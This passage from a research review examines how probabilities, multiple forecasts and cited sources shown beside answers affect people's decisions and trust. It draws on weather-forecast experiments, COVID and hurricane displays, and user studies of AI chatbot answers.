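Many of these experiments come from Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington and use a computer game adapted from one that Roulston and colleagues introduced in 2006. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a version played by 304 students. Each student managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and could spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salt cost a sixth of the penalty, so under the cost-loss rule students should salt whenever the chance of freezing is 17% or more. Students who managed their budget well won a few real dollars.

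Some students saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The rest saw the temperature with advice on whether to salt, which always followed the 17% rule. Half of the forecasts missed by about 3°F on average, and the other half by about 6.5°F.

LeClerc scored decisions by their expected cost, so a lucky gamble didn't count as a good decision. For example, leaving the roads unsalted at a 40% chance of freezing counted as a $2,400 cost whether or not they froze. The table covers the 150 students who got the more accurate forecasts first. The cost columns show how much more these students spent per day than someone following the best strategy. The last two columns cover days with accurate forecasts and a chance of freezing close to 17%.

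| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | Failed to salt at 17–23% | Salted needlessly at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 51% | 30% |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 51% | 22% |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 65% | 10% |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 54% | 21% |

Percentages reduced the extra cost by about a third, whether the forecasts were accurate or not. Frequencies did about as well. Students who saw either format also trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only the temperature.

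The percentages did not help on every kind of day, though. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23%, students who saw it as a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. The students who saw the percentage seem to have considered a figure like 20% low. Those who said they used a cutoff put it at about 31% on average, far above the 17% that would have saved them the most money. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

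The same could happen with the ibuprofen answer and its 15% chance of error. Someone who vaguely suspects that the chatbot could be wrong might ring the pharmacist, while someone who reads "about 85% likely to be right" might take the tablet. The percentage helped most students overall because it stopped them from salting needlessly and prompted them to salt when the risk was clearly high. Its benefit to chatbot users would depend on how many of them face small risks of serious harm.

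The format made no significant difference to the decisions of the 134 students who got the inaccurate forecasts first. When these students later got the accurate forecasts, they trusted them less and made worse decisions than students who had started with the accurate ones. A chatbot's users might also ignore a well-calibrated percentage if they had already caught the system making several mistakes.

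Weather forecasts are also unusually familiar. Students who saw only the temperature and reported a cutoff said they salted at about 34°F on average, two degrees above freezing, so they were allowing for forecast error without anyone telling them to. People presumably learn from years of experience roughly how wrong a forecast can be. Most people have had much less practice with AI answers and often never find out whether one was right, so a bare "yes" from a chatbot could mislead them more than a bare temperature does.

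### People who find numbers hard

Some people are probably more likely than university students to skip a percentage. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, ran the game online with adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a seven-question numeracy test. The largest experiment had 695 people in its final analysis, who could earn a bonus for good decisions. The table gives the average expected cost of a day's decision, with savings calculated before rounding.

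| | Temperature only | With the probability | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (695 people) | $1,053 | $1,020 | $32 |
| Two or fewer numeracy questions right (237) | $1,070 | $1,035 | $35 |
| High school education or less (59) | $1,115 | $1,034 | $81 |

Grounds concluded that probabilities neither helped nor harmed the least numerate people, because their $35 saving narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). But that saving is slightly larger than the saving for everyone. It is at least as plausible that the least numerate people gained about as much as the rest, but that there were too few of them to be sure, since the 237 people were divided among four formats (the table leaves out two). Two smaller experiments by Grounds also found no significant difference between formats for people with low numeracy scores.

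People with no more than a high school education gained the most, and their $81 saving was statistically significant. That figure is rough because it is based on only about 15 people per format, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that probabilities only help the well educated. In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) tested forecasts that gave a range of values and also found a benefit that didn't depend on education.

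More numerate people generally made better decisions, and in most comparisons they did so even without a probability. Grounds suggests that they may be better at estimating the risk from the temperature, or at seeing why a small chance of a large penalty is worth avoiding. Hiding the percentage therefore wouldn't remove their advantage. As in Leeper's experiment on news about Syria, showing the information to everybody seems to help without making the two groups equal.

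Motivation may matter more than numeracy. In an earlier online experiment, Grounds paid 261 people one dollar each, however well they played. Those who saw the probability trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature, but their decisions were not significantly better. Seeing the probability did improve decisions in the later experiment, which offered a bonus. Grounds didn't randomly assign people to play with or without a bonus, so something else could explain the change. But if the bonus explains it, showing a percentage to people who don't care about the result will do little for them. That would matter less for someone deciding whether to take a painkiller, who has a stronger reason to care than a small bonus.

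The people who would ignore a link may also be missing from these results. Grounds excluded 133 people, 16% of the participants, from the largest experiment. Of these, 27 seemed not to have understood the forecasts and 106 made too many mistakes on a reading task. Excluding them was reasonable because careless answers add noise, but careless readers may be the same people who skip optional detail.

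People in this game usually got the probability without asking. Grounds mentions an earlier experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn in which participants had to ask for it, and did. That is encouraging, but they may have asked because they were taking part in a study about forecasts.

### Advice with the probability beside it

A recommendation is even simpler than a point forecast, because it tells people what to do. In LeClerc's game, students in the advice group could have matched the best strategy by always following the advice. But when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, they ignored the advice to salt about half the time. Overall, their decisions were not significantly better than those of students who saw only the temperature.

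People did better when they saw the probability behind the advice. In Grounds' largest experiment, the average cost was $1,032 with advice alone, $1,020 with the probability alone and $1,012 with both. The difference between both and advice alone was statistically significant. People who saw both also trusted the forecasts more, rating their trust at 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for advice alone. People who received advice, with or without the probability, less often failed to salt when the risk was low but high enough to act on, so the advice seems to have corrected the main weakness of the probability alone.

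This is probably the closest that weather research comes to a chatbot's answer with "about 85% likely to be right" next to it. But the program that gave the advice could use the cost of salt and the size of the penalty to recommend the best action for everyone. A chatbot usually has no information about what is at stake for a user, so its advice might suit some people and not others, even if its probability is accurate.

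### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, reviewed 327 studies with support from the US National Weather Service and its parent agency. Nearly all the relevant studies found that people made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better when a forecast included a probability. The evidence is less varied than it sounds, because Joslyn co-wrote nine of the 15 studies the review cites for this finding.

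The review also shows that researchers know little about who benefits. Of its five main topics, how to communicate probabilities to a mixed audience had the fewest studies.

People seem to use the chance of rain well enough, yet many can't explain what it means. In several surveys, a substantial share of people, sometimes a majority, chose a wrong interpretation. Some thought a 30% chance of rain meant it would rain 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain over 30% of the area. The researchers generally counted as correct something like "it will rain somewhere in the forecast area on 30% of days like this".

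Juanchich and Sirota disputed in 2018 that these people had misunderstood, arguing that the official answer was clumsy. When they offered "30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" as the correct option, most people picked it. Murphy and colleagues had similarly concluded in 1980 that people know what 30% means but are unsure which event it refers to. If that's right, the remedy is to describe the event more clearly, which is much easier than teaching people probability.

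Percentages on AI answers could cause the same confusion. "85% likely to be right" might suggest that 85% of the sentences are correct, that the advice is safe for 85% of patients, or that 85% of sources agree. A user who thinks it refers to sentences might assume that the important one is fine and only minor details are wrong. A company could instead write "of 100 answers like this one, about 85 are right". LeClerc's frequency format similarly referred to "100 days like this", and it led to decisions about as good as those made with a plain percentage. But the students given the plain percentage already knew what it described, because the game told them it was the chance that the temperature would reach 32°F or less.

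Ripberger and colleagues report that people tend to see a forecast as more accurate when it contains a higher number, so a 70% chance of sun seems more reliable than a 30% chance of rain. "85% likely to be right" may therefore reassure people more than "15% likely to be wrong". On politically sensitive subjects such as gun control and climate change, people tend to interpret probabilities in ways that suit what they already believe. One study found that more numerate people did this more, so even readers who are good with numbers may misinterpret the probability a chatbot gives for an answer about gun control.

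A general statement that forecasts are estimates and that nobody can know the future can undermine trust, according to Ripberger and colleagues, who exclude such statements from their conclusion that probabilities help. The notices that AI companies put under every answer are much the same kind of statement.

### Words and numbers together

Ripberger and colleagues recommend always putting a number next to words that express probability, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance)". They credit the format to Budescu and colleagues, who worked on the wording of climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, expresses uncertainty mainly in words such as "likely". Readers interpret these words very differently, as they do "rare" in medicine.

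Combining words and numbers could also suit readers with different levels of numeracy. Ripberger and colleagues report that less numerate people tend to judge a risk by the story around it, including their own sense of how common such events are, while more numerate people rely on the number.

The position of the number seems to matter. The recommendation is to put it in or directly beside the phrase, because readers who see only "likely" will interpret it in their own way. A company that wrote "probably" in its answer and put the 85% behind a link would have the same problem as a climate report that defines "likely" in an appendix. The reviewers considered the case for adding numbers strong, but they rated studies of verbal probabilities, as a group, below average both for establishing cause and effect and for applying to the general public.

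### Ten forecasts, one summary or both

Uncertainty can also be shown as a set of competing answers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published forecasts from more than 20 research teams, along with a summary based on their medians. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, tested what happens when people see the individual forecasts, the summary or both.

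In their first study, 309 American adults advised hypothetical friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends wanted to keep the child home if there would be more than 300 new cases per 100,000 people. About a third of the participants saw forecasts from ten teams on one graph, a third saw only a summary of those forecasts, and a third saw both. Every forecast, including the summary, had a best guess and ranges around it. Participants gave a range that they were 95% sure would contain the next week's number of cases, then said what the friends should do. Those who had seen only one display then saw both and answered again.

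| Shown first | Average width of range | Width after seeing both | Advised school | Advised school after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 413.5 | 295.5 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Summary | 255.7 | 402.8 | 49.0% | 47.1% |
| Both together | 304.8 | – | 55.4% | – |

People who first saw the ten forecasts gave much wider ranges than people who saw the summary. Two of the ten teams had predicted unusually high numbers, which stood out on the graph but were not visible in the summary. The difference in width is statistically significant in a comparison of averages, but not in a test that ranks the answers from narrowest to widest. This can happen when a few people give very wide ranges and the rest barely differ between the two groups. Yang and colleagues think that the outlying forecasts strongly influenced some participants.

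Yang and colleagues say the ranges converged once everyone had seen both displays, because the remaining differences between the groups were not significant. But the order of the averages reversed, with people who had started with the summary now giving wider ranges than people who had started with the ten forecasts. Perhaps people paid most attention to what was new to them, which was the two high forecasts for those who had started with the summary and the narrower summary for those who had started with the forecasts.

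The advice hardly changed. Of the 104 people who started with the ten forecasts, 39 advised school at first and 38 did after seeing both. In the summary group, the number fell from 51 to 49. People who started with the ten forecasts remained more cautious, and the difference between the three groups was still significant at the end. So someone who opens the detail after reading a simple answer may revise their sense of the uncertainty but stick with the decision they have already made. The study may exaggerate this, because participants had just stated their advice and might have wanted to appear consistent, whereas a chatbot user can open the link before deciding.

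People who saw both displays were not significantly more confident in interpreting the graphs than people who saw only one, and did not find the graphs significantly more helpful. On a five-point scale, people with the summary alone rated their confidence at 3.6, the same as people with both. Users who never click to see the other display are therefore unlikely to complain, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't show what they had missed.

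The second study gave 316 people a decision about flu vaccination and varied the order of the ten forecasts. When the graph sorted them from the narrowest range to the widest, people gave an average range of 839, compared with 657 when the order was random. With the summary added, the averages were 589 and 513, and the difference was no longer significant. The summary seems to have made people less sensitive to an arbitrary layout choice. It could do little to change their decisions, since more than nine in ten advised vaccination whatever they saw.

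Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default, because people who see only one and never click through to the other might decide differently. That is a good reason to think the choice of display matters, but it doesn't show that people who saw both decided better. There was no right answer to score their advice against. The friends' limit of 300 cases offers a rough check, and people who saw both displays didn't do well on it. Among those who saw both from the start, 64% thought the number would probably be above the limit, yet 55% advised sending the child to school. The other groups showed about the same inconsistency.

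The results apply to AI answers only indirectly, because nobody in the study chose whether to click. Yang and colleagues assigned each person a display and showed everybody the other one as well. Of the 571 people who opened the first survey, 309 finished it, and those who gave up may have included many who would never open optional detail. Even the simplest version included a range with its summary, so it was less simple than a point answer. The study therefore compares two ways of showing uncertainty, and a summary reduced to a single number might have produced a larger difference.

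Once people had seen both displays, their self-rated numeracy made no difference to how wide their ranges were. This is mildly reassuring about showing both to everyone, although people can misjudge their own numeracy.

### The hurricane cone

Some US hurricane maps show a simple answer and its uncertainty together. A cone shows where the center of the storm could go, and a line down the middle shows the most likely path.

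Ripberger and colleagues report that track lines tend to raise people's concern but have little effect on how they interpret the probabilities. This suggests that putting a simple answer on top of the uncertainty doesn't necessarily hide it. There is then less reason to worry that readers will follow the line, ignore the cone, and conclude that a town just to one side of the line is safe. But studies of concern average over people in different places, and more concern is useful only to those at risk.

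The cone causes other misunderstandings. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruginski and colleagues in which people expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they took its width to show the storm's strength rather than forecasters' uncertainty about its path. People who saw a set of possible paths instead expected less damage and thought the forecast was less uncertain. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, separate forecasts widened people's ranges. The two high forecasts, the subject, or both may explain the difference, but designers can't assume that showing several possibilities will make users more cautious. A chatbot that lists three possible answers might lead some users to think that one of them must be right.

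### Picking a winner

When forecasts disagree, a reader with no reason to prefer one should usually give each some weight. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) studied whether people do this in two experiments with 500 participants each, reported in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*. They showed participants two or four forecasts in five kinds of graph, some with only the medians and others with ranges or full distributions. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others chose one forecast and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the graph, such as the point where two lines crossed.

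People who pick one forecast from several can look at all the detail and still end up with a point answer. This could easily happen with Microsoft's and Perplexity's Model Council features, which show what several models say about one question. A user might adopt the answer they like best, or the one from the model they usually use, and feel more confident for having seen the others. Readers can average two curves on a graph fairly easily by finding a point between them. Text answers such as "yes, it's safe" and "no, it isn't" often have no midpoint, so readers may be even more tempted to pick one.

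### Paying to see more

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what people saw, but in *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024) let people choose. That makes their experiment one of the closest to an AI answer with optional detail underneath. They asked 192 people on Mechanical Turk to play electric grid operators in an area at risk of wildfire. Winds above 50 miles per hour could bring down a live power line and start a fire, so the operators had to decide whether to shut off the power.

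Each of the 34 rounds began with one wind forecast. Participants could add up to 19 more, one click at a time, before deciding whether to shut off the power. The extra forecasts were free for 120 participants, and the other 72 participants paid a cent for each one. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision, paid a little for each shutdown, and paid five times as much if they left the power on and the wind crossed the limit.

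People with free forecasts typically looked at five or six. They looked at more when a quarter or half of the forecasts crossed the limit than when nearly all or none did. This fits the theory that people seek detail when it is likely to affect their decision, and suggests that having to click is not much of an obstacle in itself. But adding forecasts was a central part of the game, and every round displayed a button to do so. Pew's figure of one click on a cited source per hundred visits is a better guide to what people do when checking is incidental to their task.

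Charging one cent for a second forecast changed people's behavior far more than it should have. In the paid version, a correct decision earned 10 cents, a shutdown cost 5, and the penalty for leaving the power on in high wind was 25. If the chance of high wind is p, shutting down is worth 10p − 5 cents on average and leaving the power on is worth 10 − 35p, so shutting down is the better choice when p is above one-third. At a 50% chance, shutting down is worth 0 and leaving the power on is worth −7.5. At 75%, the values are 2.5 and about −16. A second forecast that corrected a mistake in those rounds would have saved between 7.5 and about 19 cents on average.

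Many people in the paid groups nevertheless decided after seeing just one forecast. They shut down the power too often when the risk was low and not often enough when it was high. Some participants always saw the lowest of the 20 forecasts first, and in the paid version they shut down the power less often than people who first saw the highest or a random one. With free forecasts, the order made no significant difference, because people usually looked at enough of them to see the full range.

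Participants didn't choose whether forecasts cost money, so the worse decisions can't simply reflect the kind of person who doesn't look at forecasts. The paid version also had larger rewards and penalties, which Matzen and colleagues intended as an incentive to buy forecasts, but people still bought very few. The setting may partly explain this result. Matzen and colleagues observe that Mechanical Turk workers are extremely reluctant to give up any part of their bonus, and that a small cost would be unlikely to stop real grid operators. Chatbot users give up seconds and attention instead of money, and may do so more or less readily than they would give up a cent.

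Of the 192 participants, 23 asked for more forecasts in two rounds or fewer. They were 15 of the 72 who had to pay and eight of the 120 who did not. In the paid group that saw the lowest forecast first, the people who rarely asked left the power on in 69% of the rounds in which the wind crossed the limit, compared with 34% for the others. Their average bonus was −15 cents, compared with 81 cents for the rest of the group.

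This pattern could mean that non-openers lose a lot by not looking. But they chose not to look, and someone who rushes through an online task might also have made poor decisions with all 20 forecasts on the screen. To separate the two explanations, Matzen and colleagues would have needed another group that saw several forecasts automatically, as in Gaines and Kuklinski's design.

Few people noticed that the first forecast was unrepresentative. After 34 rounds, only 19 of the 144 people who had seen the forecasts in a fixed order could describe that order, and most of the others thought it was random. People who based each decision on the lowest forecast had little reason to suspect that the next click would show them the highest.

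## Experiments with AI answers and optional detail

Some experiments with AI answers show uncertainty to everyone, and others let people open sources or explanations, but hardly any can measure what people lose by not opening the detail. They do provide evidence on whether detail about uncertainty helps the people who see it, and whether people who dislike mental effort benefit less.

### When everyone sees the uncertainty

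Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 American adults eight hard medical questions and gave them answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, four of which were wrong. One group of 48 saw only the answers. A second group also saw a bar showing how uncertain the model was about the answer as a whole. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The last group saw the text with its uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search Google on the same page before choosing between two options.

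| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or reduced overreliance. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% for the plain answer). They agreed more with both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Perhaps marking a few words in red made the rest of the text seem reliable.

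The diagram led people to check less for themselves. They clicked on links 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 for people with the plain answer, and searched the web less. (The paper reports these figures as shares of questions, but one of its confidence intervals extends above 100%, so they are more likely average numbers of clicks.) Some participants explained that the AI had already summarized everything important. If a company adds a detailed account of uncertainty, users may therefore read it instead of consulting a source.

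The bar is the closest of the three to "about 85% likely to be right". It had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or checked its answers, but it made them less confident in their own final answers. That is a modest benefit, because most people with the plain answer were probably too confident. They rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5, although about a third of all participants' final answers were wrong.

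Good uncertainty detail may still be useful despite the weak results. The percentages in the bar were the model's own estimates, and the researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated because real systems are often confident when they are wrong. Such percentages do little to help readers decide which answers to doubt. The questions were also hard to check. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Each display also used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the amount of detail may not be the only reason their results differed.

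The participants were also unusually wary. All of them had a degree and had used language models, and many said they checked the answers because AI systems had misled them before. They followed links far more often than the people in Pew's browsing records. The researchers excluded 83 of 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. The sample probably included few people who would never open a link under an AI answer.

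### Doubt in words

Earlier work on verbal doubt was more encouraging. In a 2024 study that also used medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues reported that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but…". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" worked less well. Villavicencio and colleagues borrowed many of their measures from this study.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows that people's reliance on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is too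 large for that. A phrase that cuts reliance to 4% suits an answer that is almost always wrong. If a company put it in front of an answer that was 85% likely to be right, it would mostly drive people away from good advice.

Milder doubt can instead make an answer more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed various claims, read an AI response and then rated the claims again. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people toward the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. Readers may take "probably" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more, even when it is wrong.

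Expressing doubt can also make an answer harder to follow. Wu and colleagues found that some participants moved away from the AI's position after reading its response, and that this happened more often with low-confidence responses. Many of these participants had misunderstood which side the response supported. Stating the answer plainly with its probability next to it would avoid this problem better than expressing doubt in every sentence.

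People may not enjoy hedging even when it helps them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people worked on a placement task with an AI partner. Those who received hedged messages made some of the best decisions but gave some of the lowest ratings for how smoothly the work went. Those who received generic messages rated the work smoothest and accepted almost everything the AI proposed. A company that used a satisfaction survey to choose between these messages would probably pick the generic ones, even though they led people to stop checking.

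It is less clear that people need an explanation of why an AI system is unsure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (about 5.6). Explaining the uncertainty did not significantly change their confidence. With the ibuprofen answer, people might still benefit from knowing that the main doubt is which tablets they take, because they would know what to check. Ratings of their confidence would not measure that benefit.

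### Sources in a list, a pop-up or a sidebar

All of these participants got the uncertainty whether they wanted it or not. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) instead varied how easily people could reach optional detail, though the detail was sources rather than uncertainty. In their experiment, 372 Americans wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that cited its sources.

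The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four layouts. The first hid the list of sources behind a button. In the second, a card describing the source popped up when people pointed at a citation. The third listed all the cards at the end of each answer, and the fourth showed them in a sidebar next to the matching text. In every layout, people could click to read the source itself. The table gives averages per person.

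| Layout | Times they pointed at a card | Times they read a source | Total reading time | Citations in essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Pop-up cards | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| List after the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

People with the sidebar pointed at six times as many cards as people with the collapsed list. Some of this must have been accidental, since the mouse crosses the sidebar on its way to other things. But people with the collapsed list read sources more often than anyone else. They saw no description of a source unless they opened the list, so clicking through was a quick way to find out what it was. Counting only clicks would have ranked the collapsed list first, although it showed people the least information.

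These rates are weak evidence of what people do when they are free to ignore the sources. Participants had to watch a video on how to open the sources before they began, and they couldn't submit their essay until they had exchanged four messages with the chatbot and cited four different sources. About 61% stopped at four messages, and the average essay had only one or two citations more than the minimum. Even under these conditions, people clicked through to a source less than once per message.

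He and Liu also had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking. As the chatbot's answers contained more citations, scores rose for people with the sidebar and stayed flat or fell for most of the others. The researchers conclude that the sidebar helps people cope with a lot of information. But their analysis implies that it lowered scores when there were few citations. Compared with the collapsed list, the sidebar reduced the overall score by 0.36 points but added about 0.02 for each citation, so the two designs would score the same at roughly 18 citations. People saw about 26 on average, which would leave a typical user only slightly better off with the sidebar.

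The number of citations wasn't random either. People who kept chatting saw more of them, and these people may have been keener to begin with. A single line such as "about 85% likely to be right" is also very different from 26 sources, so neither the harm nor the benefit of the sidebar is likely to carry over to it. The layouts made no significant difference to how much people trusted the chatbot, which is more relevant. This result suggests a company can keep supporting detail in view without making users distrust its product, at least if the detail is a list of sources rather than an admission of doubt.

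### Who benefits from having to think

Companies might worry less about hiding the detail if the people who skip it would gain little from seeing it. Researchers have studied this mainly by measuring need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy it more tend to seek out more information, so they are more likely to open the detail.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI system suggested answers, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In two simple designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of the two also showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever that confidence was low. Three other designs used *cognitive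 forcing functions*, meant to make people think before accepting the suggestion. Depending on the design, people had to decide on their own first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the simple designs. But across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people did about equally well with both kinds of design. This table shows the results when the AI was wrong, with participants split at the median score for need for cognition.

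| | Simple designs | Forcing designs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | +21 points |
| Low need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% | +17 points |
| High need for cognition: accepted the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | −20 points |
| Low need for cognition: accepted the AI's wrong choice | 50% | 37% | −13 points |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking (the high group), and warned that such designs could widen inequality. That conclusion seems too strong. It rests partly on results for the whole task, which included choosing a replacement for the ingredient. The share of correct answers on the whole task rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. But the two groups improved by nearly the same amount at finding the ingredient.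 Overreliance fell by a statistically significant amount only in the high group, but that doesn't establish that it fell more there than in the low group.

The table also shows that people who dislike thinking accepted the AI system's wrong choices less often than the others did, mostly because they made more mistakes of their own. This contradicts the idea that they accept whatever an AI system tells them. If that holds for chatbots, the people who follow a wrong answer may not be the same people who wouldn't open a link.

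The design with the button hid the AI's answer, so anyone who never clicked had to rely on their own judgment, which protected them from the AI's mistakes. For the meals the AI got wrong, people without any AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time, far more often than people with either kind of help. But they did worse over all the meals, at 42% compared with 56% or 57%. These results don't support putting uncertainty behind a link. A link labeled "How sure is this?" hides only the uncertainty, so anyone who doesn't click still sees the AI's answer, right or wrong, and misses the warning.

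The design that displayed the AI's confidence is a better model for a chatbot, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the explanation alone. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, went further and tested removing the answer. They asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. When a simulated AI system gave both a recommendation and a reason, people chose better but learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. When it gave only the reason (for example, that avocados are high in fat), people chose better and also learned. They seem to have read the reason more carefully when they needed it to work out the answer.

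Here, too, people with a high need for cognition benefited more. On later questions about the same facts, they made about 39% of the possible improvement, compared with 26% for people with a low need for cognition. Even 26% is well above the 14% that people averaged in the original experiment when they only learned whether they were right. Everyone saw the reason without having to click, so the difference can't be due to some people not opening it. The AI was never wrong, so the experiment shows who learns from good information but not who would catch an error.

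In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) report that people with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than others when they had explanations, and found the task about equally hard. The 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications, most of them with an AI prediction, its stated confidence and one of several kinds of explanation.

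Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter mainly when people have to do something to get an explanation. They cite two music recommendation studies by Millecamp and colleagues. In the 2019 study, users had to open the explanations themselves. Explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they created, and made the others less confident. In the 2020 follow-up, the explanations were always visible, and need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived them.

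The two playlist studies are weak evidence for this, which would otherwise be a good reason to show detail by default. They measured confidence and perceptions rather than whether people chose well, and they differed in more than whether people had to click. Gajos and Mamykina also found a gap when explanations were always visible. Overall, the evidence suggests that people who like thinking sometimes gain more from extra information, but others often gain too.

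In the loan experiment, the odds that people would follow the AI's prediction were about 3.4 times as high when it stated high confidence as when it stated low confidence. Yet in the main part of the experiment, which used eight applications, the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had picked the cases to balance other things, so these results don't show how well the system was calibrated in general. They do suggest that people will follow a confidence figure without knowing whether it is reliable, so showing a badly calibrated one to everybody could do more harm than hiding it.

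### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

People have to feel some doubt before they can decide to open optional detail about uncertainty. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that an AI answer can remove that doubt. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

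In one experiment, people could ask for the AI's advice on each question. In an otherwise identical experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Both experiments had comparison groups without AI. Some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while saying "I don't know" cost nothing.

| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
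|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice available, people almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, and they were right far less often. In a separate experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average. People who could ask the AI rated theirs at 76, although only 10% of their answers were correct. Few of them would have seen a reason to click "How sure is this?".

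The risk of losing money helped somewhat. It reduced the share of questions on which people asked for advice from 88% to 76%, and made them more willing to override the advice. But most people still answered questions they would have done better to leave blank. The amounts were tiny, and larger ones might have helped more.

The questions make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. An AI system that is nearly always wrong is very different from one that is right 85 times in 100, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with a more reliable system. If the advice were usually right, giving up "I don't know" would often be sensible. The experiments also gave people no information about how uncertain the advice was, so the results can't show whether a warning would have restored their doubt.

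### The missing experiment

The two experiments in the table come closest to comparing free choice with assignment. People were right slightly less often when the advice appeared automatically than when they had to ask for it (by 4 percentage points without money at stake and 2 with it). But the researchers recruited the two samples separately, and people asked for the advice so often that there were few non-askers to study. The optional information was also the answer itself rather than its uncertainty.

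No published experiment seems to have compared all three groups in Gaines and Kuklinski's design: people who see only the AI's answer, people who also see its uncertainty, and people who can click a link to see the uncertainty.

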